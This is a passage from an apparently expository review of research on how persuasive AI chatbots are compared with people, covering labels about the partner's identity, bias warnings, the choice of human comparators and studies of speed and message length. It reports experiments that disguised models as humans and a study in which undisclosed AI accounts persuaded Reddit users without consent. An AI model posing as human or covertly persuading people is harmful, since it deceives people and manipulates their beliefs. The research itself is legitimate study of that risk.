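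Comparisons between claims are less reliable. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model could spread false claims about vaccines. Human readers would rate its arguments for false and true claims equally, at 5 out of 7, but the judge takes 3 points off the arguments for false claims because it rejects their conclusions. The scores are therefore least accurate for the claims that matter most in the test. The developer sees a score of 2 for the false claims and wrongly concludes that the model is persuasive only when it argues for true ones.

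Source labels and writing style can also affect a model judge's scores in opposite ways. Model judges mark down text labelled as AI-written, but earlier evidence from research proposals suggested that they prefer AI-style writing. The same judge could therefore favour human texts when the sources are labelled and AI texts when they are not. Researchers can test for the effect of labels by swapping them, but removing all the labels does not remove the preference for style.

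Even an unbiased rating might not predict attitude change. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, compared models' judgements with actual changes of mind on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite replies and publicly mark the replies that changed their view. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each pair to the same post, in which only one reply had changed the poster's view. Eight models read each reply separately, in the role of the poster, and judged whether it would change their view.

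The models were right 54% to 59% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. The best of them, GPT-5.5, had a Cohen's kappa of 0.178, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The models gave too much weight to signs of credibility and too little to emotional appeals. They also preferred replies that stayed close to the original post's wording, whereas people were more likely to change their minds after a reply that brought in something new.

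This is a demanding test for the models, because an excellent reply can still fail to persuade a stubborn poster. Chen and colleagues don't report how well other people would have predicted the results. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024) had earlier found that models did about as well as humans at similar tasks on a different set of debates. The low scores may therefore reflect how hard it is to predict a change of mind from the text alone. Whatever the reason, a model's score is a poor substitute for an experiment on people.

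Adding more model judges may not help much. The eight models in the study by Chen and colleagues agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with the posters. Several models could therefore give an argument nearly the same score and all be wrong about whether it changes anyone's mind.

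## How beliefs about a chat partner change persuasion in live conversation

In a conversation, a person's beliefs about their chat partner can change what the partner says, whereas a written argument is the same for every reader. Someone who thinks that a chatbot can't change its position may see no point in objecting, so the chatbot can go on to its next argument instead of defending the last one. Someone who suspects a trick may demand sources, which the chatbot has to supply. Two people who talk to the same model under the same instructions can therefore read different arguments. Gallegos and colleagues found that labels on a fixed policy message made no clear difference to attitude change, but the same labels could still matter in a chat.

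Conversation is more persuasive than a fixed text. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports two British studies in which people either chatted with a model or read a 200-word message it had written. Chatting with GPT-4o changed attitudes by 2.94 percentage points more than reading its message did, an increase of 41%. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%. This implies that the messages changed attitudes by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10. Some of the difference may arise because people who chatted read more text and spent more time.

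Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) showed how a belief about a chatbot can reinforce itself. They gave 310 people one of three descriptions of the same mental health chatbot, saying that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. People who read that it cared rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. The tone of the conversations also tended to drift towards what people had been led to expect, because the chatbot built its replies on their messages. The study measured impressions and tone, not whether anyone changed their mind about an issue.

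### Telling people that a model is human

Researchers can isolate the effect of a belief about the partner by having a model write every reply and telling some participants that a person is writing. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments of this kind that Tomaino carried out with Jung. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening, and the model argued for the opposite of the view they first stated. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who thought they were talking to another participant.

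Tomaino attributes this to a belief that AI is harder to persuade than a person. People rated it that way in pilot studies, and many said that it could not really hold an opinion or that its position was hard-coded. If people think arguing with an AI is pointless, they have less reason to think up objections, so they talk themselves out of the opposing view less often.

The label probably caused both differences, but the link between the two is less certain. People who already find an argument convincing have less to object to, so persuasion could partly explain the lack of objections. An experiment could test this by requiring some participants to write an objection to every reply.

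*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found no such advantage for the AI label. Of its 955 participants, 506 described a conspiracy theory they believed and 449 described another belief that most experts would reject. GPT-4o then argued against the belief for two rounds. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was "an expert", and gave half the conversations a more human tone. On a scale from 0 to 100, confidence fell by about 10 points for the conspiracy theories and about 5 for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the tone made a significant difference.

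The "expert" label may have been too weak to test the belief properly, because an expert could be a machine. In comments at the end, 45% of the people in the expert group described their partner as human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result. More people dropped out of the expert group (47.5%) than the AI group (42.7%), but assuming that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind did not change the result either.

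Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor (a likelihood ratio that compares two statistical models) of about 518,000 in favour of a model that ignores the label and the tone. This is weaker evidence that the label has no effect than its size suggests, because the rejected model had six extra terms, for the label, the tone and their combinations with each other and with the type of belief. If each term contributed equally, the evidence against any one of them would be only about 9 to 1.

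In *Artificial Influence?*, persuasion depended on who the supposed human was. All 1,690 participants held at least one false or unsupported belief, and those who received the treatment talked with ChatGPT for up to five rounds. The researchers told them their partner was ChatGPT, an expert on the topic or a fellow survey respondent who disagreed. The supposed expert reduced certainty significantly more than the supposed respondent did, but ChatGPT under its own name did not. Goel (2025), one of the researchers, warns in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* that this gives people a reason to put human names on AI-written messages.

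Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found that a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories less when people knew it was an AI. They had expected the opposite. The final sample was 554 people in the United States and Britain who had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. Claude Sonnet 4 argued with each person against a conspiracy theory they believed, except in a control group, which chatted with it about the fire department. Confidence in the theory rose by 0.8 points in the control group. It fell by 7.1 points among people who knew their partner was an AI, and by 12.9 points among people who thought it was a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The difference between these last two groups was 5.9 points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 9.2).

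To make the human label believable, the researchers added delays and occasional spelling mistakes, and ran the study only during office hours. Even so, they excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of the group given that label, and made no matching exclusions from the AI group. Like the exclusions by Gallegos and colleagues, these may have made the human label look more effective than it was.

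By a rough calculation from the reported figures, the gap would have been about 4 points if the 87 had changed their confidence as much as the AI group did. If their confidence had not changed at all, the gap would have been 1.7 points, which could easily be chance. The human label therefore probably did increase persuasion, but 5.9 points may overstate the effect.

| Study | What the supposed human was | Subject | More persuasive label |
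|---|---|---|---|
| Tomaino | Another participant | Everyday opinions | AI |
| Boissin and colleagues | "An expert" | Conspiracy theories and other doubtful claims | No clear difference |
| *Artificial Influence?* | A fellow respondent | False or unsupported beliefs | No clear difference |
| *Artificial Influence?* | An expert | False or unsupported beliefs | Human |
| Ballot and colleagues | A student, journalist or trainee | COVID-19 conspiracy theories | Human |

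Expertise can't explain the whole pattern, because the supposed humans in Ballot and colleagues' study were not medical experts. Perceived neutrality may explain more. Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, and those who saw their partner as neutral tended to lose more confidence in the theory. In Lu and colleagues' earlier study of written messages, by contrast, people thought ChatGPT was less biased than a human expert. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have grown warier of chatbots, especially when the subject is their health. But participants rated neutrality after the conversation, so some may have called the AI biased because it had just argued against their beliefs.

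Arguing back may also matter more on some subjects than on others. Nobody can look up whether morning exercise is better for a particular person, so whether that person is persuaded depends largely on how hard they defend their preference. A conspiracy theory makes factual claims, so a model can answer objections with evidence. This difference could explain why the AI label helped only in Tomaino's experiments, but no study seems to have varied the subject and the label together. Boissin told Dolan (2025, *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*) that a null result in one setting does not mean the source never matters.

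### Warning people that a model is biased

Beliefs about an AI can also change persuasion when people know their chat partner is an AI. The 28% reduction mentioned earlier comes from an experiment in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026). Its participants were 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT then argued for the economists' view for three rounds.

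Before the conversation, a quarter of participants saw only a blank waiting screen. Another quarter read that AI systems can be biased in general. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The last group read the same warning, along with facts about political donations and statements by Sam Altman, who heads the company that makes ChatGPT. They also saw a photograph of Altman with a politician from the party they opposed. The donations, statements and photographs were all real.

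| What people saw first | Fall in agreement with the misconception (0 to 4 scale) |
|---|---|
| Blank screen | 1.20 |
| General warning about bias | about 1.17 |
| Warning of bias against their party | 0.93 |
| The same, with facts about Altman | 0.86 |

The general warning made almost no difference, so people were reacting to the claim that the bias went against their own side, not just to the word "bias". The stronger of the two party warnings reduced the change by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%), and the weaker one reduced it by 23%. According to the published version, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 34.4% of people who had strongly agreed with the misconception reversed their view after the blank screen, compared with 22.1% after the stronger warning.

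Everyone in the experiment heard ChatGPT's arguments, so there was no true control group. Agreement would probably have fallen a little even without the arguments, because the researchers chose people for holding a misconception, and a few will have overstated their agreement the first time. If that drop were 0.2 points, ChatGPT's persuasive effect would be 1.00 points after the blank screen and 0.66 after the stronger warning, a reduction of 34%. So the published percentage may be a little too low.

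People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, although DiGiuseppe and Robison had expected that people might make less effort with a biased partner. The researchers measured argumentativeness by having a language model choose the more argumentative transcript in each pair. They found little sign that people became more dismissive, but they note in the published paper that dismissiveness was harder to measure reliably.

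They see the extra arguing as a sign of motivated reasoning, but it could also be sensible. A source that would argue for a policy whether or not it worked provides weaker evidence, and a listener who suspects this has good reason to question it more closely. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the warning gave people reason both to doubt ChatGPT and to dislike it. Warning people of a bias towards their own party could separate the two, because someone who wanted only to be accurate should then become more sceptical too.

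The stronger warning also lowered rated persuasiveness, by 0.31 standard deviations, compared with 0.22 for agreement with the misconception. People may have been somewhat more reluctant to admit that a biased chatbot had persuaded them than to change their answer. People's trust in AI before the experiment made no clear difference to the effect of the warnings.

In both Tomaino's experiments and the one by Ballot and colleagues, people who argued back less changed their minds more. But in Ballot's experiment, people facing a labelled AI reported arguing back, if anything, slightly more than people who thought they were facing a human. An AI label therefore doesn't always discourage people from arguing back, and its effect seems to depend on what they think an AI is like.

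### Beliefs that people form during the conversation

Most studies that compare AI with human persuaders do not give the partner a false identity. Some leave the partner's identity unstated and ask participants afterwards whether they thought it was an AI or a person. Salvi and colleagues (2025) did this in debates on US political and social issues, in which participants faced either GPT-4 or another person. According to FBK Magazine, when there was a clear difference in persuasiveness, GPT-4 with some personal information about its opponent did better than humans 64.4% of the time. PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality* reports that about three quarters of the people who debated GPT-4 recognised it as an AI, and that those who believed their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position.

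According to Reason, the researchers suggested that losing an argument to a machine hurts people's pride less than losing to a person. This is plausible, but participants formed their beliefs about their opponent during the debate and were not randomly assigned them. The arguments themselves may have affected both those beliefs and whether participants changed their minds.

Beliefs about a chat partner can seem to change persuasion even when they have no effect. Suppose 200 people debate an AI, and their beliefs about it don't affect how far they move. The AI argues well with 100 of them, who move 10 points toward its position, and badly with the other 100, who move 2. Good arguments make people more likely to guess that they are facing an AI, so 90 people in the first group guess this, but only 60 in the second. The 150 people who think they faced an AI then move 6.8 points on average, while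 the 50 who think they faced a human move 3.6. This 3.2-point difference comes from how well the AI argued, which affected both people's opinions and their guesses.

A similar bias could work in the opposite direction. If clumsy, repetitive replies revealed the AI, the people who recognised it would tend to be those who had heard the worst arguments. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025) reports that people were more critical of a model's arguments when they knew or suspected that an AI was involved. The study had only 51 debates, and both debaters were models in 13 of them.

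Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured how well people identify a partner without being told who it is. The conversations were about reasoning questions with correct answers, on subjects such as physics and probability. In one of their four experiments, 263 people discussed five of these questions with either GPT-5 or another participant. The partner argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. The researchers called both kinds of partner "an advisor".

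At the end, 94% of those who had talked to GPT-5 correctly said that their partner was an AI. Of those who had talked to a person, 53% also said that their partner was an AI, so they did no better than guessing. GPT-5's messages arrived about as often as human ones, roughly every 30 seconds, but were four times as long. People may therefore have recognised the AI from how much it wrote in that time, regardless of the quality of its arguments.

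GPT-5 got people to agree with its assigned answer 83% of the time, compared with 65% for the human advisors. The experiment gives little evidence on whether recognising GPT-5 as an AI made people more or less likely to agree with it, because only nine people took it for a human, too few to show a difference. Eight of them accepted its final answer, compared with 69% of those who recognised it. Among people with a human advisor, those who guessed "AI" and those who guessed "human" were about equally likely to be persuaded.

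People also learn about a partner from its record. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, one model always argued for the right answer in the first four conversations and another always argued for the wrong one. When participants found out the correct answer after each conversation, they later accepted the reliable model's advice 67% of the time and the unreliable one's only 21%. When they didn't find out, the figures were 38% and 48%, so they had not learned to distrust the unreliable model.

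The experiment with human advisors, in which everyone learned the correct answers, shows how much an advisor's record of being right can change the comparison between AI and humans. In the fifth conversation, GPT-5 succeeded 55% of the time if it had been right in half of the earlier ones, and 90% if it had been right in all of them. Human advisors succeeded 45% and 51% of the time. The AI's lead was 10 percentage points after a mixed record and 39 after a perfect one. A study in which people talk to the model only once can't capture trust built this way, and might underestimate or overestimate how persuasive a familiar assistant would be.

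### What a measured AI advantage contains

When a model persuades people better than humans do, its measured advantage has two parts. One is the effect of the words, including how many there are and how fast they arrive. The other is the effect of what people believe about the speaker. If a belief has the same effect whoever is writing, then

measured advantage = effect of the words + (p₁ − p₂) × effect of believing that the partner is an AI

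where p₁ is the share of people with an AI partner who think it is an AI, and p₂ is the share of people with a human partner who think so. When everyone knows the truth, p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 0, so the whole effect of the belief is included. The belief drops out only when the two shares are equal. With the figures from Jones and colleagues, the difference is 0.94 − 0.53, or 0.41, so two fifths of the effect remains although nobody revealed the partner's identity.

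Participants' beliefs about their partner could matter for the single-blind comparison in which Hackenburg and colleagues found a 4.6 pp advantage over elite debaters. Suppose their participants guessed whether their partner was an AI as accurately as those in the GPT-5 experiment. If believing that the partner is an AI raises persuasion by 5 pp, about 2 pp of the advantage comes from the belief and 2.6 pp from the words. If the belief lowers persuasion by 5 pp, the advantage from the words is almost 6.7 pp. The experiments with false labels found effects in both directions, so it isn't clear which way to adjust the result.

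Researchers can separate the two parts by varying both who writes the replies and who participants are told is writing them. This two-by-two design produces four groups. The persuasive effects in this table are invented.

| | Told that the partner is an AI | Told that the partner is human |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes the replies | 9 pp | 12 pp |
| Human writes the replies | 6 pp | 7 pp |

A study with only honest labels would compare 9 pp for an AI labeled as an AI with 7 pp for a human labeled as a human, and report a 2 pp advantage for AI. In the full table, the AI's words are 3 pp more persuasive than a human's when people think they are talking to an AI and 5 pp more persuasive when they think they are talking to a human, an average of 4 pp. The AI label lowers the effect by 3 pp when an AI writes and by 1 pp when a human does, an average of 2 pp. The honest comparison combines the two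 averages (4 − 2 = 2), so it shows only half the advantage of the AI's words.

The relevant comparison is still 9 with 7 for an openly labelled campaign chatbot, and 12 with 7 for one that poses as a person.

None of the conversation experiments above fills all four cells. In the studies with false labels, a model wrote every reply, so they cover only the top row. Jones and colleagues and Hackenburg and colleagues varied who wrote the replies but did not assign the writer a stated identity. Haverals and Martin came close to the full design by swapping labels, but they used fixed passages of prose rather than conversations.

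The design also needs many participants. With 500 people in each cell and a standard deviation of 25 points in the ratings, as in the earlier example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.8 to 6.2 pp for the average effect of the words and from about −4.2 to 0.2 pp for the average effect of the label. Even 2,000 people might therefore not be enough to show that the label mattered. Estimating how differently the label affects AI-written and human-written replies would take four times as many people for the same precision.

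The human persuaders must not know what their partners have been told, or they might write differently to someone who thinks they are a machine. Participants also have to believe the labels, but researchers can keep doubters in the analysis and adjust for how many people believed the label. Suppose that 95% of people told "AI" think their partner is an AI, as do 35% of those told "human". The label then changed the belief of about 60% of people, so a 2 pp difference between the labels implies that the belief has an effect of about 3.3 pp on the people whose belief changed. This adjustment works only if the label has no effect except through the belief.

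Researchers can disguise a model as human by slowing it down and adding spelling mistakes, and they can use the same disguise in every condition to keep the comparison fair. But if speed and length help make the model persuasive, the disguise removes some of the advantage the study was meant to measure.

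## How the choice of human comparator and test conditions carries an expectation

Like the decision to disguise a model as human, researchers' choices of people, pay, prompts, writing limits and measurement dates can reflect what they expect of AI. Researchers make these choices before they collect any data, and the choices can decide much of the outcome.

The prompt alone can greatly change how persuasive a model is. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked about politics with one of 19 models. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight persuasion strategies. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect by 2.29 percentage points, compared with telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. The next-best strategy added 1.37 points. The model version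 mattered even more, with a gap of 3.5 points between two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training.

Hackenburg and colleagues used the facts-and-evidence strategy in their experiments on attitudes. If it helped their models by the same amount, it accounts for half of the 4.6 pp lead over elite debaters. A researcher who expects humans to win might think a bare instruction is the natural test of a model, while one who expects the model to win might think anything less than the best-known prompt understates what it can do. Both could defend their choice, but they would report quite different leads.

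The choice of human comparator has a similar influence. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, advises anyone who reads that AI outperformed people to check how well the people did. Collins's example is a study of 195 medical questions that physicians had answered on a Reddit forum. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, compared with 22% of the physicians' answers. However, physicians' replies to strangers on a forum are a poor guide to their work with patients.

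### Two opposite errors

People who expect a model to resemble a person may read human qualities into it. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how often computer science papers describe systems in human terms, using a program that estimates whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence about a system better than "it". By December 2024, 48% of abstracts about large language models contained at least one such sentence, up from just over 40% in January 2023. Such wording is often harmless shorthand. Ibrahim and Cheng worry more about the assumptions behind it, such as that a test designed for people measures the same ability in a model.

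In persuasion research, this error can lead us to explain a correct result wrongly. If a person changed as many minds as a chatbot does, we would probably credit their charm or their insight into other people. The chatbot might have neither and persuade people in some other way.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe the opposite error of holding models to human standards without a good reason. One form, auxiliary oversight, is to assume that a model that fails a test lacks the ability being tested, when something else about the test may have caused the failure. The other, mechanistic chauvinism, is to assume that a model that succeeds by a method unlike ours lacks real ability.

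Their example of auxiliary oversight concerns long sentences with nested clauses. Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled the grammar better than language models. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

To illustrate mechanistic chauvinism, Millière and Rathkopf imagine a model that adds numbers by a general method that no human uses. They argue that this model can add because its method works for sums it has never seen, whereas a model that had only memorised a long list of sums could not add. Real ability should therefore be judged by how widely a method works rather than by how closely it resembles a human one.

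A related mistake is to score machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do, which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". Someone who doubts that a chatbot could match human persuasion may have a great orator in mind, but the randomly chosen laypeople in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues shifted opinion by less than 5 percentage points.

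### What makes a comparison fair

Psychologists who compare adult humans with infants or animals have long faced this problem. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone borrows their distinction between competence, what a system knows or can do, and performance, what it does in a particular test. Babies stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, which suggests that they drop their toys because they can't control their hands well, not because they know nothing about gravity.

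Firestone recommends three ways to make a test fairer, with examples from image recognition:

- Researchers can give the machine human limits. Tiny changes to a picture can make a program mistake a cat for a dog, although people see no difference. When researchers made programs view pictures through a simulated human retina, the changes needed to fool them were large enough to make the cat look doglike to people too.
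- They can give people the machine's limits. A program may label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", which seems absurd until one learns that it had to pick from a fixed list. People who had to choose from the same labels agreed with the program more often than chance would predict.
- They can adapt the task to each side. People recognise an object in a small piece of a photograph until the piece shrinks below a critical size, when they suddenly fail. Programs seemed to get worse only gradually, but researchers had selected the pieces to suit human vision. With pieces selected to suit the programs, the programs failed suddenly as well.

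These steps don't settle every case. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* accepts that many comparisons have been unfair, but says it is still unclear whether unfair tests explain the differences between human vision and artificial networks.

Researchers may also disagree about which test is fair. *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans* (Leivada, Dentella and Günther, 2024) defends an experiment that asked 80 people and three early GPT models whether sentences were grammatical. The people did better. Hu and colleagues reanalysed the results by comparing the probabilities the models assigned to paired sentences, such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". By this measure, the models did almost perfectly.

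Leivada and colleagues call this a double standard, because the people had judged one sentence at a time while the models only had to rank two. They looked for a probability cut-off that would separate good sentences from bad ones individually, but even the best one classified only 60% of sentences correctly for one model and 58% for another. Millière and Rathkopf take the other side, arguing that answering a question about grammar is an extra task, which a model could fail while still being sensitive to grammar. Leivada and colleagues reply that people find the question very easy.

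The cut-off test has a weakness too, because a model's probability for a sentence also depends on how common the words are. A grammatical sentence about an unusual subject can therefore score lower than an ungrammatical one about an ordinary subject. Leivada and colleagues answer that people don't need a second sentence for comparison, so a model that does need one is different from people. That is a good reason to deny that models judge grammar as people do, but a much weaker reason to deny that they have learned any grammar.

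### Ordinary forum users

Studies of persuasion have used increasingly demanding human comparators. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), from the University of Zurich, compared AI with whoever was writing on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where posters award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. AI-run accounts replied to 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025.

| Who wrote the reply | Share of replies that earned a delta |
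|---|---|
| Forum users | 2.7% |
| AI that saw only the post | 16.8% |
| AI that also received guesses about the poster's age, politics and so on | 18.0% |
| AI trained on replies that had earned deltas | 9.0% |

The researchers randomly assigned posts to the three kinds of AI, but did not randomly assign them to AI or human replies. The human figure is an average that weights passing remarks and careful arguments equally. The comments came from people who chose which posts to answer and were not paid to persuade anyone.

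The test conditions favored the AI. It wrote 16 replies to each post, and a model judge picked the one to publish. The researchers also skipped posts that required knowledge of anything after 2023, which some of the models lacked. Choosing from 16 drafts may have helped only a little, because Chen and colleagues found that models were barely better than chance at predicting which replies had changed a poster's mind.

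The AI's advantage shrank but did not disappear when the comparison was with experienced users who had already earned at least 30 deltas. The AI with personal information had a higher success rate than 98% of them, and the AI trained on successful replies had a higher rate than 75%. The second system imitated the forum's most successful users, yet it earned deltas only about half as often as the other two systems. Persuading people does not seem to require writing like a successful human, although the systems also used different models, which may explain part of the gap.

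The researchers discarded 583 posts, more than half of the total, that the posters or others later deleted. If the three groups were about the same size, the AI earned around 70 deltas on the remaining 478 posts. Even if it had earned none on the deleted posts, its overall rate would have been 6.6%, more than twice the human rate.

The people who received these replies had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but that the principal investigator received a warning. The researchers then decided not to publish, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). Without a full paper, outsiders can't check how the deletions or the choice of human comments affected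 the result.

### Crowd workers with money at stake

Unpaid human persuaders might do as well as a model if they had a reason to try. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) therefore paid both the human persuaders and the people they tried to persuade. Online participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some took it alone, and others chatted with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

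Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 67.5% of the time and the human persuader's 59.9% of the time. But these rates include people who would have chosen that answer anyway. Researchers can subtract their share using the results of people who took the quiz alone.

| Persuader | Share of correct answers when arguing for the right answer | Share of correct answers when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
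| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Human persuaders raised accuracy by 7.8 percentage points when they argued for right answers and lowered it by the same amount when they argued for wrong ones. Claude raised it by 12.2 points, about one and a half times the human effect, and lowered it by 15.1 points, almost twice the human effect.

Several features of the test influenced the size of this lead. Liu and colleagues banned web searches, partly to keep AI-written text out of the human group. The ban also stopped human persuaders from looking up facts, while Claude could draw on what it had learned in training. Claude also wrote about 70 words per question, compared with about 14 for the humans.

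The length of the quiz also affected the comparison. Claude's lead over human persuaders in getting people to choose its answer was about 13 points on the first question and fell by about one point with each further question, to about 4 points on the last. The human persuaders stayed as effective as they were at the start. A one-question quiz would therefore have made Claude look much stronger than it did by the end of this one. The decline was concentrated on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer, perhaps because quiz takers had caught it doing so before.

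A team that had started with DeepSeek v3 instead might have reported, as its main finding, that AI and motivated people were about equally persuasive. In a second experiment, people chose DeepSeek's answers 62.6% of the time, compared with 59.3% for human persuaders on the same types of question, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.073). This comparison is less reliable because the human figure came from the first experiment.

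### From laypeople to champion debaters

Crowd workers may have little skill at persuasion even when they try hard. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments comparing language models with people who had progressively stronger credentials as persuaders. They first held a four-round tournament among 1,154 laypeople and invited roughly the best tenth back. They also recruited debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

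| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Their persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 paid hours of research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

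The AI's effect was about 13 percentage points in every comparison. The AI was 2.7 times as persuasive as random laypeople but only 1.6 times as persuasive as debaters, so the choice of comparator greatly changed the size of its lead but not who won. All four leads were statistically significant, and the lowest bound of any 95% confidence interval was 3.1 percentage points.

In some respects, the design favoured the debaters. They voted on which policy positions they could argue most persuasively, and the AI had to argue for the same ones. They could also win the same prizes as the tournament winners, and their bonus depended on how well they did compared with the AI. No individual did better than the AI in the main analysis of the first two experiments, where the highest estimate for any person was 9.9 pp, compared with 13.9 pp for the AI.

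It also matters who is being persuaded. The AI's lead was 8.7 pp among people who started fairly opposed to the policy (at the 25th percentile of support) and 3.7 pp among those who started fairly favourable (at the 75th). A study of a campaign's existing sympathisers might therefore find less than half the lead found among sceptics.

The canvassers did worse than the debaters despite their experience and much higher pay. They had no practice conversations, and some of their skill may depend on voice, facial expression and timing, which a typed chat removes. Firestone's distinction between performance and competence applies to people too, so a canvasser's poor performance in text does not show a lack of competence on the doorstep. Hackenburg and colleagues agree that spoken persuasion needs separate tests, although they cite research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive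 on video than in writing.

### Donations and later attitudes

An attitude scale may seem a poor test of canvassers, whose job is to raise money. In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from the same firm tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 study bonus to Save the Children. Hackenburg and colleagues chose this charity because the firm had raised £824,297 for it between 2016 and 2023. They also helped the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, by prompting it to explain what individual donations achieve, a strategy that had worked in an earlier study.

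Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p. The difference of 14.7p (95% confidence interval 11.3p to 18.1p) came both from more people donating and from donors giving more. Participants gave up real money, so they weren't just moving a slider to please the researchers, but the money was a small bonus from the study itself. Persuading someone to set up a monthly payment could require different skills, including building trust over longer than a ten-minute chat.

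The size of the effect also depends on when it is measured. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people from the first three experiments for their opinions again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 pp to 1.5 pp. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the original conversation.

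A researcher who waited only a month might have reported something in between. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, compared with about 15% in the later follow-up. The models and issues differed, so the two figures don't show how a single effect fades over time. Still, someone who expects AI persuasion to be fleeting has a reason to measure later than someone who expects it to last.

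### Coaching the humans and constraining the AI

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap between the debaters and the AI from both sides. They invited 43 of the debaters back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person. They could also pick any moment in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there.

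After studying the AI, the debaters wrote more like it. Their messages became 19% longer, and they made 54% more checkable claims. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 percentage point, which could be chance (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). If the AI had been winning with a rhetorical trick, eight hours of study might have been enough to copy it, but a model's writing speed is harder for a person to copy.

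The AI and the human debaters differed most visibly in speed. In the first experiment, the debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to write one, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a difference in throughput, the amount of text a persuader produces in a given time. In the second experiment, they added a constrained AI, with a target length of 51 words per message and a delay of about 92 seconds before each one.

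Delaying the messages was simple, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore reset each model's target every day with this formula:

new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average message length in words, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. If E is 51 and a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations, its new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words, so that shorter later messages make up for the longer earlier ones.

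| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Persuasive effect compared with unconstrained AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | −6.0 pp |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | −4.1 pp |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 | −4.2 pp |
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The debaters' deficit before coaching is 6.0 pp here, rather than 4.6 pp, because this analysis estimates the AI's effect separately for each experiment. Constraining the AI removed its entire lead over the coached debaters, leaving a difference of 0.0 pp (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

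### Why more text persuades

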